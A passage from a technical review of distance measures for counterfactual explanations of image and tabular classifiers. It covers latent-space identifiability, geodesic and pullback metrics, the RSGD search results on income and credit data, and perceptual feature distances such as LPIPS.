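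Arvanitidis and colleagues also note that latent distances have no physical units. We can only tell whether a distance of 138 between two faces is large or small by comparing it with other distances from the same generator.

### Coordinates that the data do not fix

A latent distance depends on which of many equally good generators one happens to have trained. The relevant idea is *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the data distribution fixes it, so that it is the same in every model that fits the data equally well. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, call two models equivalent if they produce the same data distribution. If a map $A$ translates the codes of one into the codes of the other, an identifiable distance has to satisfy

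$$d(z_1,z_2)=d\bigl(A(z_1),A(z_2)\bigr)$$

for every such $A$.

In probabilistic principal component analysis, which has a linear generator and a Gaussian prior, the data determine the codes up to a rotation, which does not change the distances between them. Deep generators allow many more translations of the codes, including ones that change these distances.

Take a generator $G$ with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian prior. Rotate each code $z$ around the origin by the angle

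$$\theta(r)=\frac{\pi(r^2-1)}{3},$$

where $r$ is the length of $z$. Codes at different distances from the origin turn by different amounts, so the latent space twists like a stirred drink. The new generator first undoes the twist and then applies $G$. Every image that the old model could make, the new one can make too. The probabilities also stay the same, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on $r$, and the twist moves each code around its own circle without squeezing the area anywhere. No amount of data could tell the two models apart.

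The distances do change. At $r=1$ the angle is zero, and at $r=2$ it is $\pi$, half a turn. If the query's code is $(1,0)$ and there are two candidate counterfactuals, this happens:

| | Old code | New code | Old distance from query | New distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Candidate B | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.35, 0.35) | 1.5 | 1.4 |

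Both generative models produce the same images, but the nearest counterfactual is A in the first and B in the second. If A darkens the hair and B adds a beard, the explanation changes even though the explained model and the data stay the same.

Training may be unlikely to produce such a twisted generator, but it only weakly constrains the distances between latent codes. When Syrota and colleagues retrained a model of gene activity from scratch, the distances between cell types changed significantly. Training can still favor one of two equivalent generators, because a VAE's objective involves its encoder as well as the data distribution. The usual encoder can only output simple bell curves, which may fit one generator better. Network design and the training algorithm also make some generators more likely than others.

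Gradient descent depends on the latent coordinates even when the loss leaves out the distance, because it follows the direction in which the prediction changes fastest per unit of latent distance. Latent-CF and the method of Dombrowski and colleagues therefore both have this problem. The proof that a well-trained flow keeps the search near the data holds whether or not the flow is twisted, but the search's choice among changes that stay near the data depends on the flow.

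For the same reason, latent proximity scores aren't comparable between methods that use different generators. With one fixed generator, the scores are at least consistent, but the ranking they produce may still be an accident of training.

Identifiability alone doesn't make a distance useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 for identical codes and 1 for all others. It is the same in every equivalent model, but it can't rank different codes by how close they are to a given one.

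### Concentration in high dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, the distances between unrelated points become nearly equal. Beyer and colleagues (1999) asked when a nearest neighbour is still meaningful in such a space, and Aggarwal and colleagues (2001) studied the effect further. According to *The Curse Revisited* (2021), people widely take this effect to mean that distances are meaningless.

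If two independent standard Gaussian codes have $n$ numbers each, every coordinate of their difference has variance 2, so their squared distance averages $2n$. The distance is about $\sqrt{2n}$, with a standard deviation close to 1 however large $n$ is. In two dimensions, the mean distance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 512 dimensions, two codes are about 32 apart, give or take 1, and even the nearest of 10,000 unrelated codes to a given code would be about 29 away.

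The effect also occurs in non-Gaussian data. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) compared Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data and found that, after standardisation, the relative spread of distances shrank in the same way for all four.

This concentration is a serious problem for counterfactuals with unrelated starting points. If a method begins each search from a fresh random code, two results may be about 32 apart whether they show nearly the same face or quite different ones, so a diversity score built on that distance would be almost constant. The concentration applies to independent points, and a query and its counterfactual usually aren't independent, because the search starts from the query's own code. If one search moves the code by 3 and another by 6, the second distance is twice the first in any number of dimensions.

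That reply only works if the search stays close to where it began. It did on faces, where the counterfactuals of Dombrowski and colleagues were on average 138 from their own query and 380 from other images of the query's class. On handwritten fours, however, the two distances were 35 and 40, so the counterfactuals were only slightly nearer to their own query. For the adversarial digits, both distances were about 42. Two independent Gaussian codes with 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a standard MNIST image, would be about 40 apart. A likely cause is the black border, whose pixels hardly vary, so a flow has to magnify tiny differences in them to fit a Gaussian distribution.

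A second reply is that the number of coordinates overstates the data's real dimension. If data vary in only ten directions, their distances spread out as they would in roughly ten dimensions, even if each point has 512 coordinates. The main message of one chapter of *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) is that high-dimensional data tend to lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) offers this as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers still work in high dimensions. The same paper notes that concentration can make it impossible to pick out the single nearest point within a cluster. This matters for a counterfactual search, which has to find the nearest acceptable image and not just the right class.

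Straight-line distance between latent codes can include differences that have no effect on the image. A generator may use only ten of its 512 latent numbers, but codes drawn from the prior still vary in all 512. Two codes that agree on the ten used numbers decode to the same image, yet they are about 32 apart because of the other 502. A VAE's encoder often avoids this problem because the average it gives for an unused number tends to stay near zero whatever the image. Codes drawn at random for a GAN still have the problem because they vary in the unused numbers.

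Distances with low contrast can still rank points correctly. *The Curse Revisited* separates true differences from noise and shows that neighbours can still be correct even when noise makes up most of the distance. If noise adds nearly the same amount to every distance, the distances become similar but their ranking stays the same.

### Holes and separated classes

Straight-line distance measures every part of latent space the same way, whether or not any data lie there. For example, codes drawn from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian have a length of about 22.6, give or take 0.7, so almost none lie near the origin. The midpoint between two unrelated codes has a length of about 16, so the straight line between them passes through a region where the generator was trained on almost no codes.

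A counterfactual can be realistic even if the straight line to it crosses a region of latent space that decodes to unrealistic examples. But a step-by-step search may stop in such a region as soon as the prediction flips, and a short latent distance would then make the result look like a good explanation. The generator's error estimate may not reveal the problem. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that a VAE's estimate of this error was sometimes high and sometimes low away from the data.

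Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, replace the straight step with a small network that moves the code in several successive steps. A second network must return the code to the query, and a discriminator penalises unrealistic images along the way. The path can therefore bend around a hole, though the method's proximity term still adds up pixel differences.

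*LeapFactual* attributes part of the problem to where a generator stores class information. It describes an image of a digit as a combination of class features (which digit it is) and residual features (the handwriting). An ordinary generator mixes both in one code, so changing the digit tends to alter the handwriting too. With many classes, the search may also have to cover a long distance and pass through other classes before it reaches the target.

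A conditional generator receives the class as a separate input, so the latent code only has to describe the rest of the image. To make a counterfactual, one keeps the code and switches the class, so the latent distance between query and counterfactual is zero, however much the image has changed. Even when the codes differ, a straight line between codes from different classes has no clear meaning, because each class has its own region and no continuous path connects these regions.

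LeapFactual connects the two kinds of latent space by flow matching. It runs a learned flow backwards with the query's current class to remove class information, then forwards with the target class to add new information. Doing this completely would send all digits with the same handwriting to the same counterfactual, so the method takes many small steps and stops when the prediction changes. On a version of MNIST with measured stroke shapes, 98.7% of its counterfactuals reached the target class, compared with 94.2% for a conditional generator and 82.8% for a gradient search in LeapFactual's VAE. The relative error in stroke area was 0.17 for LeapFactual and about 0.25 for the other two. The comparison measured similarity by properties such as stroke thickness and slant, not by latent distance.

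### Disentangled codes

One remedy for mixed codes is to train a *disentangled* latent space, in which separate latent numbers control separate properties. How much this helps depends on which properties it separates and who supplies the labels.

The mildest version separates information relevant to the prediction from everything else. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) does this for models that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. An encoder produces a code, and an extra network is trained to recover the explained model's prediction from it. The encoder is trained to make that network fail, which removes information about the prediction from the code. The decoder receives the code and the prediction separately. To make a counterfactual, one keeps the code fixed and gradually moves the prediction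 towards its target.

This approach needs no human labels, because the explained model's predictions serve as supervision, but it needs a new generator for each model explained. Zhao and colleagues also warn that searching in latent space doesn't guarantee few changes in the input.

Another weakness is that the method's distances cannot rank counterfactuals with the same target. The code stays the same by design, and the only remaining difference, the change in the prediction, is equal for all of them. The decoder may also add features that tend to accompany a prediction in the training data, whether or not the explained model uses them.

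Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, use class labels to arrange the latent space instead. Each class gets several Gaussian clusters, and the method moves from the query's code towards a cluster centre. Users can choose among the points along the way, trading closeness to the query against being typical of the new class. Distance to a centre is therefore useful, but the labels only organise the classes and don't determine what a step within a cluster means.

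A distance that measured changes in smile, hair colour and age would need a latent number for each of them. Requiring the latent numbers to be statistically independent doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in the twisting example the first number controlled the smile and the second the hair colour. After the twist, both numbers affect both properties, but they are still independent and Gaussian, and the model fits the data just as well. Syrota and colleagues report that existing solutions rule out the twisted version by using labelled data, restrictions on the model (such as linearity), or both.

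Even with perfect labels, the distance would still depend on how each property is scaled. With a standard Gaussian prior, a step of 1 along a property's latent dimension means one standard deviation of that property in the training data. If nearly all the portraits in a dataset face the camera, turning the head by a few degrees could add as much distance as going from a faint smile to a broad grin.

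## Distance along the surface that the generator produces

The straight-line distance between two codes depends on how the generator arranges its latent space. An alternative is to move from one code to the other in small steps and add up how much the generator's output changes at each step. This measures the length of a path along the surface that the generator produces, and the codes only mark positions on that surface. The distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest such path between them.

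### From the Jacobian to the geodesic

Take a code $z$ and a very small step $dz$. The generator's output changes by almost exactly $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of rates that appeared in the gradient of REVISE. It has one row for each output entry and one column for each latent number. The squared length of the output change is

$$\|G(z+dz)-G(z)\|_2^2\approx(J\,dz)^T(J\,dz)=dz^T\,(J^TJ)\,dz.$$

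The matrix $M(z)=J^TJ$ is the *pullback metric*. It is a local ruler, which gives the length of a small step from $z$ in any direction as measured in the generator's output. (In geometry, "metric" means a rule for measuring small steps like this one, whereas earlier it meant a distance between any two points.)

For a longer path $\gamma(t)$ through latent space, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, one adds up the small steps:

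$$\text{Length}(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^T\,M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt.$$

The shortest path between two codes is a *geodesic*, and its length is the *geodesic distance*. This distance is symmetric, because a path has the same length in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, because joining a path from $x$ to $y$ with one from $y$ to $z$ gives a path from $x$ to $z$.

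The simplest curved example is a generator with one latent number, $G(z)=(\cos z,\sin z)$, whose outputs trace a half-circle as $z$ goes from 0 to $\pi$. The Jacobian is $(-\sin z,\cos z)$, so $M=\sin^2z+\cos^2z=1$ everywhere, and the length of the curve from one end to the other is $\pi\approx3.14$. The straight line between the ends has length only 2, but it passes through points the generator can't produce.

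Now recode the same half-circle by setting $z=u^2$. The new code $u$ runs from 0 to $\sqrt\pi\approx1.77$, so the latent distance between the ends falls from 3.14 to 1.77 although the outputs are the same. The Jacobian with respect to $u$ is $2u\,(-\sin u^2,\cos u^2)$, which gives $M=4u^2$ and a length of

$$\int_0^{\sqrt\pi}\sqrt{4u^2}\,du=\int_0^{\sqrt\pi}2u\,du=\pi.$$

Recoding the latent space doesn't change geodesic distances, because the metric assigns more length to each unit of latent distance wherever the recoding compressed the space. The ranking of candidates by geodesic distance therefore stays the same, while their ranking by latent distance can change. Suppose that in the old code the query is at $z=1$ and two candidate counterfactuals are at 0 and 2.5. Their latent distances from the query are 1 and 1.5 in the old code but 1 and 0.58 in the new one, so the nearest candidate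 changes. Their geodesic distances are 1 and 1.5 in both codes, so the first candidate remains the nearest.

Geodesic distance can also differ when pixel distance is the same. Suppose a generator draws a black square, 16 by 16 pixels, on a white image, and its one latent number sets the square's horizontal position. Once the old and new squares no longer overlap, the pixel $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$, whether the square has moved 50 pixels or 100. Along the surface, each pixel of movement changes 16 pixels at the front edge and 16 at the back, which adds $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ to the length. The geodesic distance is therefore about 283 for a move of 50 pixels and 566 for a move of 100.

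### Computing a geodesic

With more than one latent number, many paths connect two points, and measuring the distance requires finding the shortest. Arvanitidis and colleagues look for it by numerically solving the classical system of differential equations that every geodesic satisfies. These equations contain the inverse of $M$ and the derivatives of $M$, which require second derivatives of the generator.

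*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* avoids both with a chain of codes $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_T$. The two ends stay fixed at the codes of interest, and the others start at equal intervals on the straight line between them. Gradient descent then moves the inner codes to reduce the *energy* of the chain,

$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\|G(z_{i+1})-G(z_i)\|_2^2.$$

The energy is easier to minimise than the length because it also controls the spacing. A path has the same length however the codes bunch up along it, while squaring makes one long gap cost more than two short ones. The chain with the least energy is therefore short and evenly spaced. The gradient for one inner code is

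$$\nabla_{z_i}E=-T\,J(z_i)^T\bigl(G(z_{i+1})-2G(z_i)+G(z_{i-1})\bigr).$$

The vector in brackets points from the output of $z_i$ towards the midpoint of its neighbours' outputs. Multiplying by $J^T$ removes the part of this vector perpendicular to the surface, so each code's output moves along the surface towards a position between its neighbours.

The chain needs enough codes to follow the curve closely. On the half-circle, a single link has length 2, the straight-line distance that a pixel-style measure would give. Two equal links total 2.83 and ten total 3.13, which is close to the half-circle's length of $\pi$.

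The paper used ten links and 32 latent numbers for its images, so each pair of images required an optimisation over 288 numbers. It compared 400 faces with one another, which makes 79,800 pairs. Straight-line distance would need one subtraction per pair. A counterfactual search with geodesic distance in its loss also takes a lot of computation, because the candidate moves at every step and each new position requires a new geodesic.

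For models with an encoder, the paper replaces $J^T$ with the Jacobian of the encoder, which is faster to compute. This assumes that encoding a decoded image returns the original code, which is only roughly true of a VAE. Gradient descent can also settle on a path that is shorter than nearby paths but not the shortest overall. If the data have a hole, for example, the path may go round the longer side because it started there.

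The benefit of computing the geodesic depends on the surface. On a saddle-shaped toy surface, the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. For the faces and house numbers in the previous section, there was little to gain because the generated surfaces had almost no curvature. A surface can be bent without having curvature in this sense. For example, rolling up a sheet of paper doesn't change the length of any line drawn on it, so the paper stays flat.

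The paper also tested whether geodesic distance groups similar images better than straight-line distance does. The test used 400 faces in four equal groups, based on hair colour and whether the mouth was open, and 500 house-number images in ten groups, based on the digit. The score was one minus the share of the total squared distance that fell within groups. Geodesic distance scored 0.778 on faces and 0.9025 on digits, compared with 0.764 and 0.9021 for straight-line distance.

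A distance unrelated to the groups would score almost as high. With four groups of 100, about a quarter of all pairs fall within a group, so such a distance would score 0.752. With ten groups of 50, it would score 0.902. Both distances therefore gave a little information about the groups for faces, but almost none for house numbers. The agreement between the two distances is not evidence that either is good.

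Where the surface is nearly flat, one compromise is to decode a few points on the straight latent line and add up the output changes between them. This requires no optimisation, and with enough points the total can't be less than the geodesic distance. But the straight line may be different in another generator of the same data, so the result still depends partly on the latent coordinates.

### What stays fixed when the model is retrained

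Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distance is identifiable. Suppose two generators $G_a$ and $G_b$ produce the same surface, and let $A$ map the codes of the first to codes of the second, so that $G_b(A(z))=G_a(z)$. A path $\gamma$ in the first latent space and its image $A(\gamma)$ in the second then decode to the same curve, so they have the same length. The shortest distance between two points on the surface is therefore the same under both generators.

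Twisting the latent space, which reversed the order of two candidates in the previous section, therefore has no effect on distance along the surface. Angles, areas and volumes on the surface are identifiable for the same reason. None of this requires labels or a change to how the model is trained.

The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work. There are four:

- the latent space is closed and bounded;
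- the generator is injective, which means that different codes always give different outputs;
- $J$ has full column rank, so that every small latent step changes the output to first order;
- all the generators under comparison produce exactly the same surface.

The first condition is a technicality, since numbers in a computer have a limited range. The third can fail without much harm. In the recoded half-circle, $M=4u^2$ is zero at $u=0$, but a single point adds nothing to a length. If a generator leaves some latent numbers unused, the third condition fails everywhere, but those numbers don't affect the length, so codes that differ only in them are at distance zero.

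Injectivity matters more. If the half-circle generator continues to $z=2\pi$, it draws a full circle that starts and ends at $(1,0)$. Two points on either side of $(1,0)$, 0.2 apart along the circle, then have codes at opposite ends of the latent space, and the only path between them goes the long way round, a distance of 6.08. A second generator that starts at $(-1,0)$ can produce exactly the same data but give a distance of 0.2, so geodesic distance is no longer identifiable. Real data, such as photographs of an object on a turntable, can have this shape. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary VAEs need not be injective and call this an open issue.

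They list normalizing flows and diffusion models among the generators that satisfy the assumptions. But a flow has as many latent numbers as the input has entries, so its "surface" fills a whole region of input space. The shortest path between two images in such a region is usually a straight line, which makes the geodesic distance the ordinary pixel $L_2$ distance. This distance is the same for every model because it doesn't depend on the model, but it brings back all the problems of pixel distance. The theorem therefore offers something new only for generators that compress the data.

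No two training runs satisfy the last assumption exactly, and it isn't enough for their surfaces to be close. If a zigzag follows a straight line of length 1, with every segment at 45 degrees to the line, its length is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Making the teeth smaller brings the zigzag closer to the line but doesn't change its length. Geodesic distance depends on the generator's slopes as well as its outputs, so two models can produce nearly identical images throughout and still give different lengths. Between classes, where training data are scarce, even the outputs may differ.

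Syrota and colleagues also show that straight-line latent distance can be identifiable as a distance along the surface only if the pullback metric is constant, which forces the surface to have zero intrinsic curvature. A sphere can't meet this condition, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances. Zero curvature isn't sufficient, because a half-circle has zero intrinsic curvature and the recoding above still changed its latent distances. In their view, one has to choose between a flat generator and a curved one, for which distances take much more computation.

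### The retraining experiment

The theorem's assumptions hold only approximately in practice, so Syrota and colleagues tested whether geodesic distances are still more stable than latent distances. They trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. This ratio, the *coefficient of variation*, has no units, so they could use it to compare the stability of latent and geodesic distances.

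They ran this experiment on two models. The first was a VAE with an injective decoder and two latent dimensions, trained on three classes of handwritten digits. The second was an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions, trained on celebrity faces. Its decoder might not have been injective, although they checked that the decoder's Jacobian had full rank.

Geodesic distances varied less for both digits (t = −8.64) and faces (t = −22.33). The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for each, which would normally mean no evidence of an effect, because its null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary *less*. If the hypotheses were swapped, as is usual, both p-values would be close to zero.

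For faces, the images along the geodesic looked much like those along the straight latent line, which fits the earlier finding of low curvature. The two distances still differed clearly in stability. So even where a straight line is an acceptable path, its length in latent space may not be a reliable distance.

Some of the stability may come from averaging over decoders. Each model had eight decoders to account for uncertainty, and the geodesic calculation used all of them. This averaging should steady the result by itself, and it wasn't applied to the straight-line distances. The coefficient of variation also penalizes latent distance for differences in scale between models. If one model's latent distances were all twice as large as another's, the coefficient would be high for every pair, but the nearest counterfactual would be the same in both. A counterfactual search needs a stable ranking,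 which the experiment didn't measure.

### Searching along the surface

A search can follow the surface without computing any geodesics. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use the pullback metric to correct each gradient step. Their method, RSGD (Riemannian stochastic gradient descent), updates the code by

$$z'=z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2},\qquad r=M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\ell,$$

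where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\eta$ the step size.

To see what $M^{-1}$ does, write the latent gradient as $J^T\nabla_x\ell$, where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient in input space. Before normalisation, the output then moves in proportion to

$$J\,(J^TJ)^{-1}J^T\,\nabla_x\ell.$$

The corrected step is the part of the input gradient that lies along the surface. An ordinary latent step moves the output by $JJ^T\nabla_x\ell$, which also scales each direction according to how strongly the generator stretches it. At the top of the half-circle, for an input gradient of $(1,1)$, the corrected step is $(1,0)$ in either code. The ordinary step is $(1,0)$ with code $z$ but $(6.28,0)$ with code $u$. With several latent numbers, the direction of the ordinary step can change too.

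The correction can take a search out of the data. In the thin strip of the previous section, an ordinary latent step stayed inside the data because it shrank the upward part of the gradient $(1,10)$ almost to nothing. The corrected step is $(1,10)$ again, which leads straight out of the data. There are two latent numbers and two outputs, so the "surface" is the whole plane and the correction removes no part of the gradient. A corrected search therefore needs some other way to stay near the data.

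### Why uncertainty has to grow away from the data

The pullback metric can supply that reason if the generator also estimates its own error. For each code, a VAE's decoder can output a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every entry. Arvanitidis and colleagues show that the expected pullback metric then has two terms:

$$\overline M(z)=J_\mu^TJ_\mu+J_\sigma^TJ_\sigma.$$

The second term makes a step longer when the generator's uncertainty changes along it. If the standard deviation of a single pixel rises from 0.1 to 10 as the path enters an empty region and falls back as it leaves, the path is at least 19.8 long, even if the mean image stays the same. Only changes in $\sigma$ count, so this term adds length as the path enters and leaves the region, but none where $\sigma$ is constant.

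An ordinary network doesn't make $\sigma$ large away from the training data, because it learns $\sigma$ only where there are data. Arvanitidis and colleagues replace it with a radial basis function network, which predicts the precision $1/\sigma^2$ from how close a code is to a set of centres among the training codes. Far from every centre, the precision drops towards zero, so $\sigma$ becomes large. They then ran random walks in the latent space of a model trained on video frames. Walks that used straight-line steps moved away from the data, while walks that used the new metric rarely did.

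Making the precision fall with distance from the centres weakens the claim that the geodesic distance is independent of the latent coordinates. The centres and the fall-off around them depend on straight-line distances between codes, so retraining the model may change where the precision is low. The researcher also chooses how quickly the precision falls and how low it can go, and these settings partly determine the geodesic distance across a gap.

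Pegios and colleagues adopt the same network. They illustrate its effect with a wavy three-dimensional sheet that has a hole in the middle and a classifier whose boundary crosses it. Ordinary gradient descent took paths through the hole, both on a VAE's codes and in a normalizing flow, while RSGD went around it. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that a flow keeps the search near the data, but their proof covers steps off a thin sheet and doesn't rule out paths through a hole in it.

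### Results on income and credit data

Pegios and colleagues also test a variant, RSGD-C, which measures output changes by their effect on the explained model. It replaces $J^TJ$ with $J^TJ_h^TJ_h\,J$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h(x)$, the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, and it treats the uncertainty term in the same way. Steps should then add more length near the decision boundary, where the activations change quickly. Changes that don't affect these activations add no length, so minimizing it doesn't discourage unrelated edits.

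The tests used the Adult income data (7,859 people whom the model correctly placed in the lower-income class) and the Give Me Some Credit dataset (1,220 people). Each VAE had five latent dimensions. All methods used the same update with a step size of 0.1, except that ordinary gradient descent had the identity matrix in place of $M$. The "penalty" in the table is a REVISE-style term for the distance between query and candidate. Distances from the query are squared $L_2$. The paper calls them $L_2$, but several are smaller than the corresponding $L_\infty$ distance, which is possible only if they are squared. Distance from the data is the distance to the nearest training record.

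| Search | Steps | Adult: flip rate | Adult: from query | Adult: from data | Credit: flip rate | Credit: from query | Credit: from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.024 |
| Ordinary with penalty | 50 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.023 |
| RSGD | 50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| RSGD-C | 50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.015 |
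| Ordinary | 150 | 0.99 | 2.84 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.026 |
| RSGD | 150 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.024 |
| RSGD-C | 150 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.022 |

The distances after 50 steps make the Riemannian methods look better than they are. On Adult their counterfactuals were much closer to the query, but the distances exclude the roughly three in ten searches that had not yet flipped the prediction. Searches that flip it early tend to start near the decision boundary, where a short move is enough. The update also shortens the distances, because multiplying by $M^{-1}$ turns each step towards latent directions in which the output changes little. Every step has the same latent length, so 50 corrected steps usually change the output less than 50 ordinary ones.

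After 150 steps on Adult, the flip rates were nearly equal, but RSGD's counterfactuals were closer to the training data. They were 0.05 from the nearest training record, while those from ordinary descent were 0.20 away even after 50 steps, and 0.12 away with the penalty. The comparison with the penalised search is the most informative because RSGD moved further from the query (1.14 compared with 0.87) and still ended closer to the data, so smaller moves can't explain the difference.

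The results differ on the credit dataset, where ordinary descent after 50 steps and RSGD after 150 ended at about the same distance from the query and about the same distance from the data. Ordinary descent flipped every prediction, while RSGD flipped 93%. With the penalty, ordinary descent was clearly closer to the query and still flipped 97%. Most of RSGD's apparent advantage on this dataset comes from moving more slowly.

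Pegios and colleagues also compared the first point on each path at which the classifier reached a given confidence, which is a fairer test. On Adult, the Riemannian methods produced points closer to both the query and the data across confidence levels, but took more steps. On credit, RSGD-C moved further from the query than RSGD to reach the same confidence. Pegios and colleagues suggest that RSGD-C's paths might be more realistic because the classifier guides them, but they didn't test this.

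Every method changed columns that were supposed to stay fixed, about one per person on average. These columns were sex, race and age in the Adult dataset, and age in the credit dataset. A path along the surface can include any change that occurs in the data, such as a decrease in age.

These tables and latent spaces are small. Pegios and colleagues note that existing ways of making uncertainty grow with distance from the data, including the one they use, are limited to low-dimensional latent spaces, and that Jacobians require more computation as generators become more complex. They suggest ensembles of decoders for larger problems and leave diffusion models to future work.

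### The distance underneath

The pullback metric depends on a choice of how to measure small changes in the output. Its general form is $J^TM_XJ$, where $M_X$ defines local distances in input space. If $M_X$ is the identity matrix, every small step has its pixel $L_2$ length. RSGD-C uses the classifier's activations instead, and the perceptual geodesics of Zaher and colleagues use features from a robust network.

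The sliding square example shows how much the distance depends on this choice. Suppose its generator has a second latent number that fades the square to white. Erasing the square changes 256 pixels by 1 each, which is a path of length $\sqrt{256}=16$. The shortest way to move the square 50 pixels is now to fade it out completely and fade it in again at the new place, a distance of 32. Moving it 100 pixels is also a distance of 32, so the geodesic distance no longer distinguishes the two moves.

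Shifting the square by five pixels covers a distance of about 25 along the surface, more than deleting it does. Plain pixel distance orders the two changes more sensibly, with 12.6 for the shift and 16 for the deletion. The generator can make every image along the surface paths, and the surface distance is the same in any latent coordinates, but a search that minimised this distance would delete the square rather than shift it.

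Syrota and colleagues recognise that they may have replaced one difficult problem with another. They answer that most data come with units of measurement, which make it much easier to choose a distance on the outputs, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. This is a good answer for measurements such as weights or lengths. Pixels also have a unit, brightness, but adding up changes in brightness gave deleting the square a shorter distance than moving it.

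## Distances taken from the features of a neural network

A trained network turns an image into *features*, the activations of its hidden units, and one can compare two images by their features instead of their pixels. In the simplest case this *feature distance* is

$$d(x,x')=\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2,$$

where $h(x)$ lists the activations in one layer. A unit in a deep layer responds to a large patch of the image, so moving a black square by a few pixels may affect it much less than deleting the square. Which changes count as small now depends on what the network learned in training.

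### LPIPS

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a feature distance tuned to human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). To compute it:

1. Feed both images through a network trained to classify photographs, and record the activations at several layers. With the network VGG16, *AEROBLADE* (2024) uses five layers.
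2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel activations to length 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a learned weight.
4. Take the squared difference between the two images, average it over positions, and add up the layers.

As a formula,

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\bigl\|w_l\odot\bigl(\hat h^l_{ij}(x)-\hat h^l_{ij}(x')\bigr)\bigr\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat h^l_{ij}$ holds the scaled activations of layer $l$ at position $(i,j)$, $w_l$ the channel weights, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ the layer's height and width.

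Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. At one position the activations are (3, 4) for the query and (4, 3) for the counterfactual, and the other three positions match. Scaled to unit length, the activations become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. Multiplying these differences by channel weights of 1 and 0.5, then squaring and adding them, gives 0.05. Averaged over the four positions, the layer contributes 0.0125 to the distance. If the counterfactual's activations had been (6, 8), the layer would have contributed nothing, because scaling keeps only the proportions between channels.

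The weights come from an experiment in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights so that the distances predict these choices. On this data, deep features beat all the older measures by large margins, whichever network they came from, including networks trained without labels.

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) reports that LPIPS agrees with people's choices 84% of the time for distortions made by neural networks, but only 61% of the time for deblurred images. Guessing would give 50%, and no measure could reach 100% because people disagree with one another. These people compared damaged copies of the same patch. They did not judge whether a new smile changes a portrait more than darker hair does, which is the sort of comparison a counterfactual search needs.

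It isn't obvious which network to use either. According to the survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), features that are better for classification are also better at matching human judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues that found this relation can be negative. It also questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep features.

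### Similarity of faces and of whole images

For portraits, researchers often use a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Face verification accuracy* is the share of query–counterfactual pairs that pass. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, consider this too coarse, because a counterfactual changes so little that nearly every pair passes. They skip the yes-or-no decision and report the cosine similarity between the network's codes for the two images, $r$ and $r'$:

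$$\frac{r\cdot r'}{\|r\|_2\,\|r'\|_2}.$$

For a smile classifier, DiME had a verification accuracy of 98.3%, and ACE, a later method by the same researchers, had 99.9%. Their average similarities differed more, at 0.73 and 0.87.

The usual network was trained on VGGFace2, a collection of photographs for recognising people across pose and age. It was trained to give photographs of the same person similar features, whether she is smiling or serious, young or old. This suits explanations of a smile or age classifier, since the intended change adds little distance. But the score is a weak check on other changes, because a new background or different lighting should also add little distance.

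For images other than faces, Jeanneret and colleagues take the codes from SimSiam, a network trained without labels. During training, SimSiam receives two altered copies of one photograph and learns to give them similar codes. The alterations usually include cropping, mirroring and colour changes, so an unintended colour shift across a counterfactual may hardly lower its score. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) uses the same measure.

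The choice of features can change which method's counterfactuals are closer to the query. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, CECAS, with ACE on a classifier that tells Persian cats from Egyptian ones. CECAS was closer by average LPIPS distance, at 0.047 compared with 0.153 for ACE, but ACE was slightly closer by SimSiam similarity, at 0.894 compared with 0.874 for CECAS.

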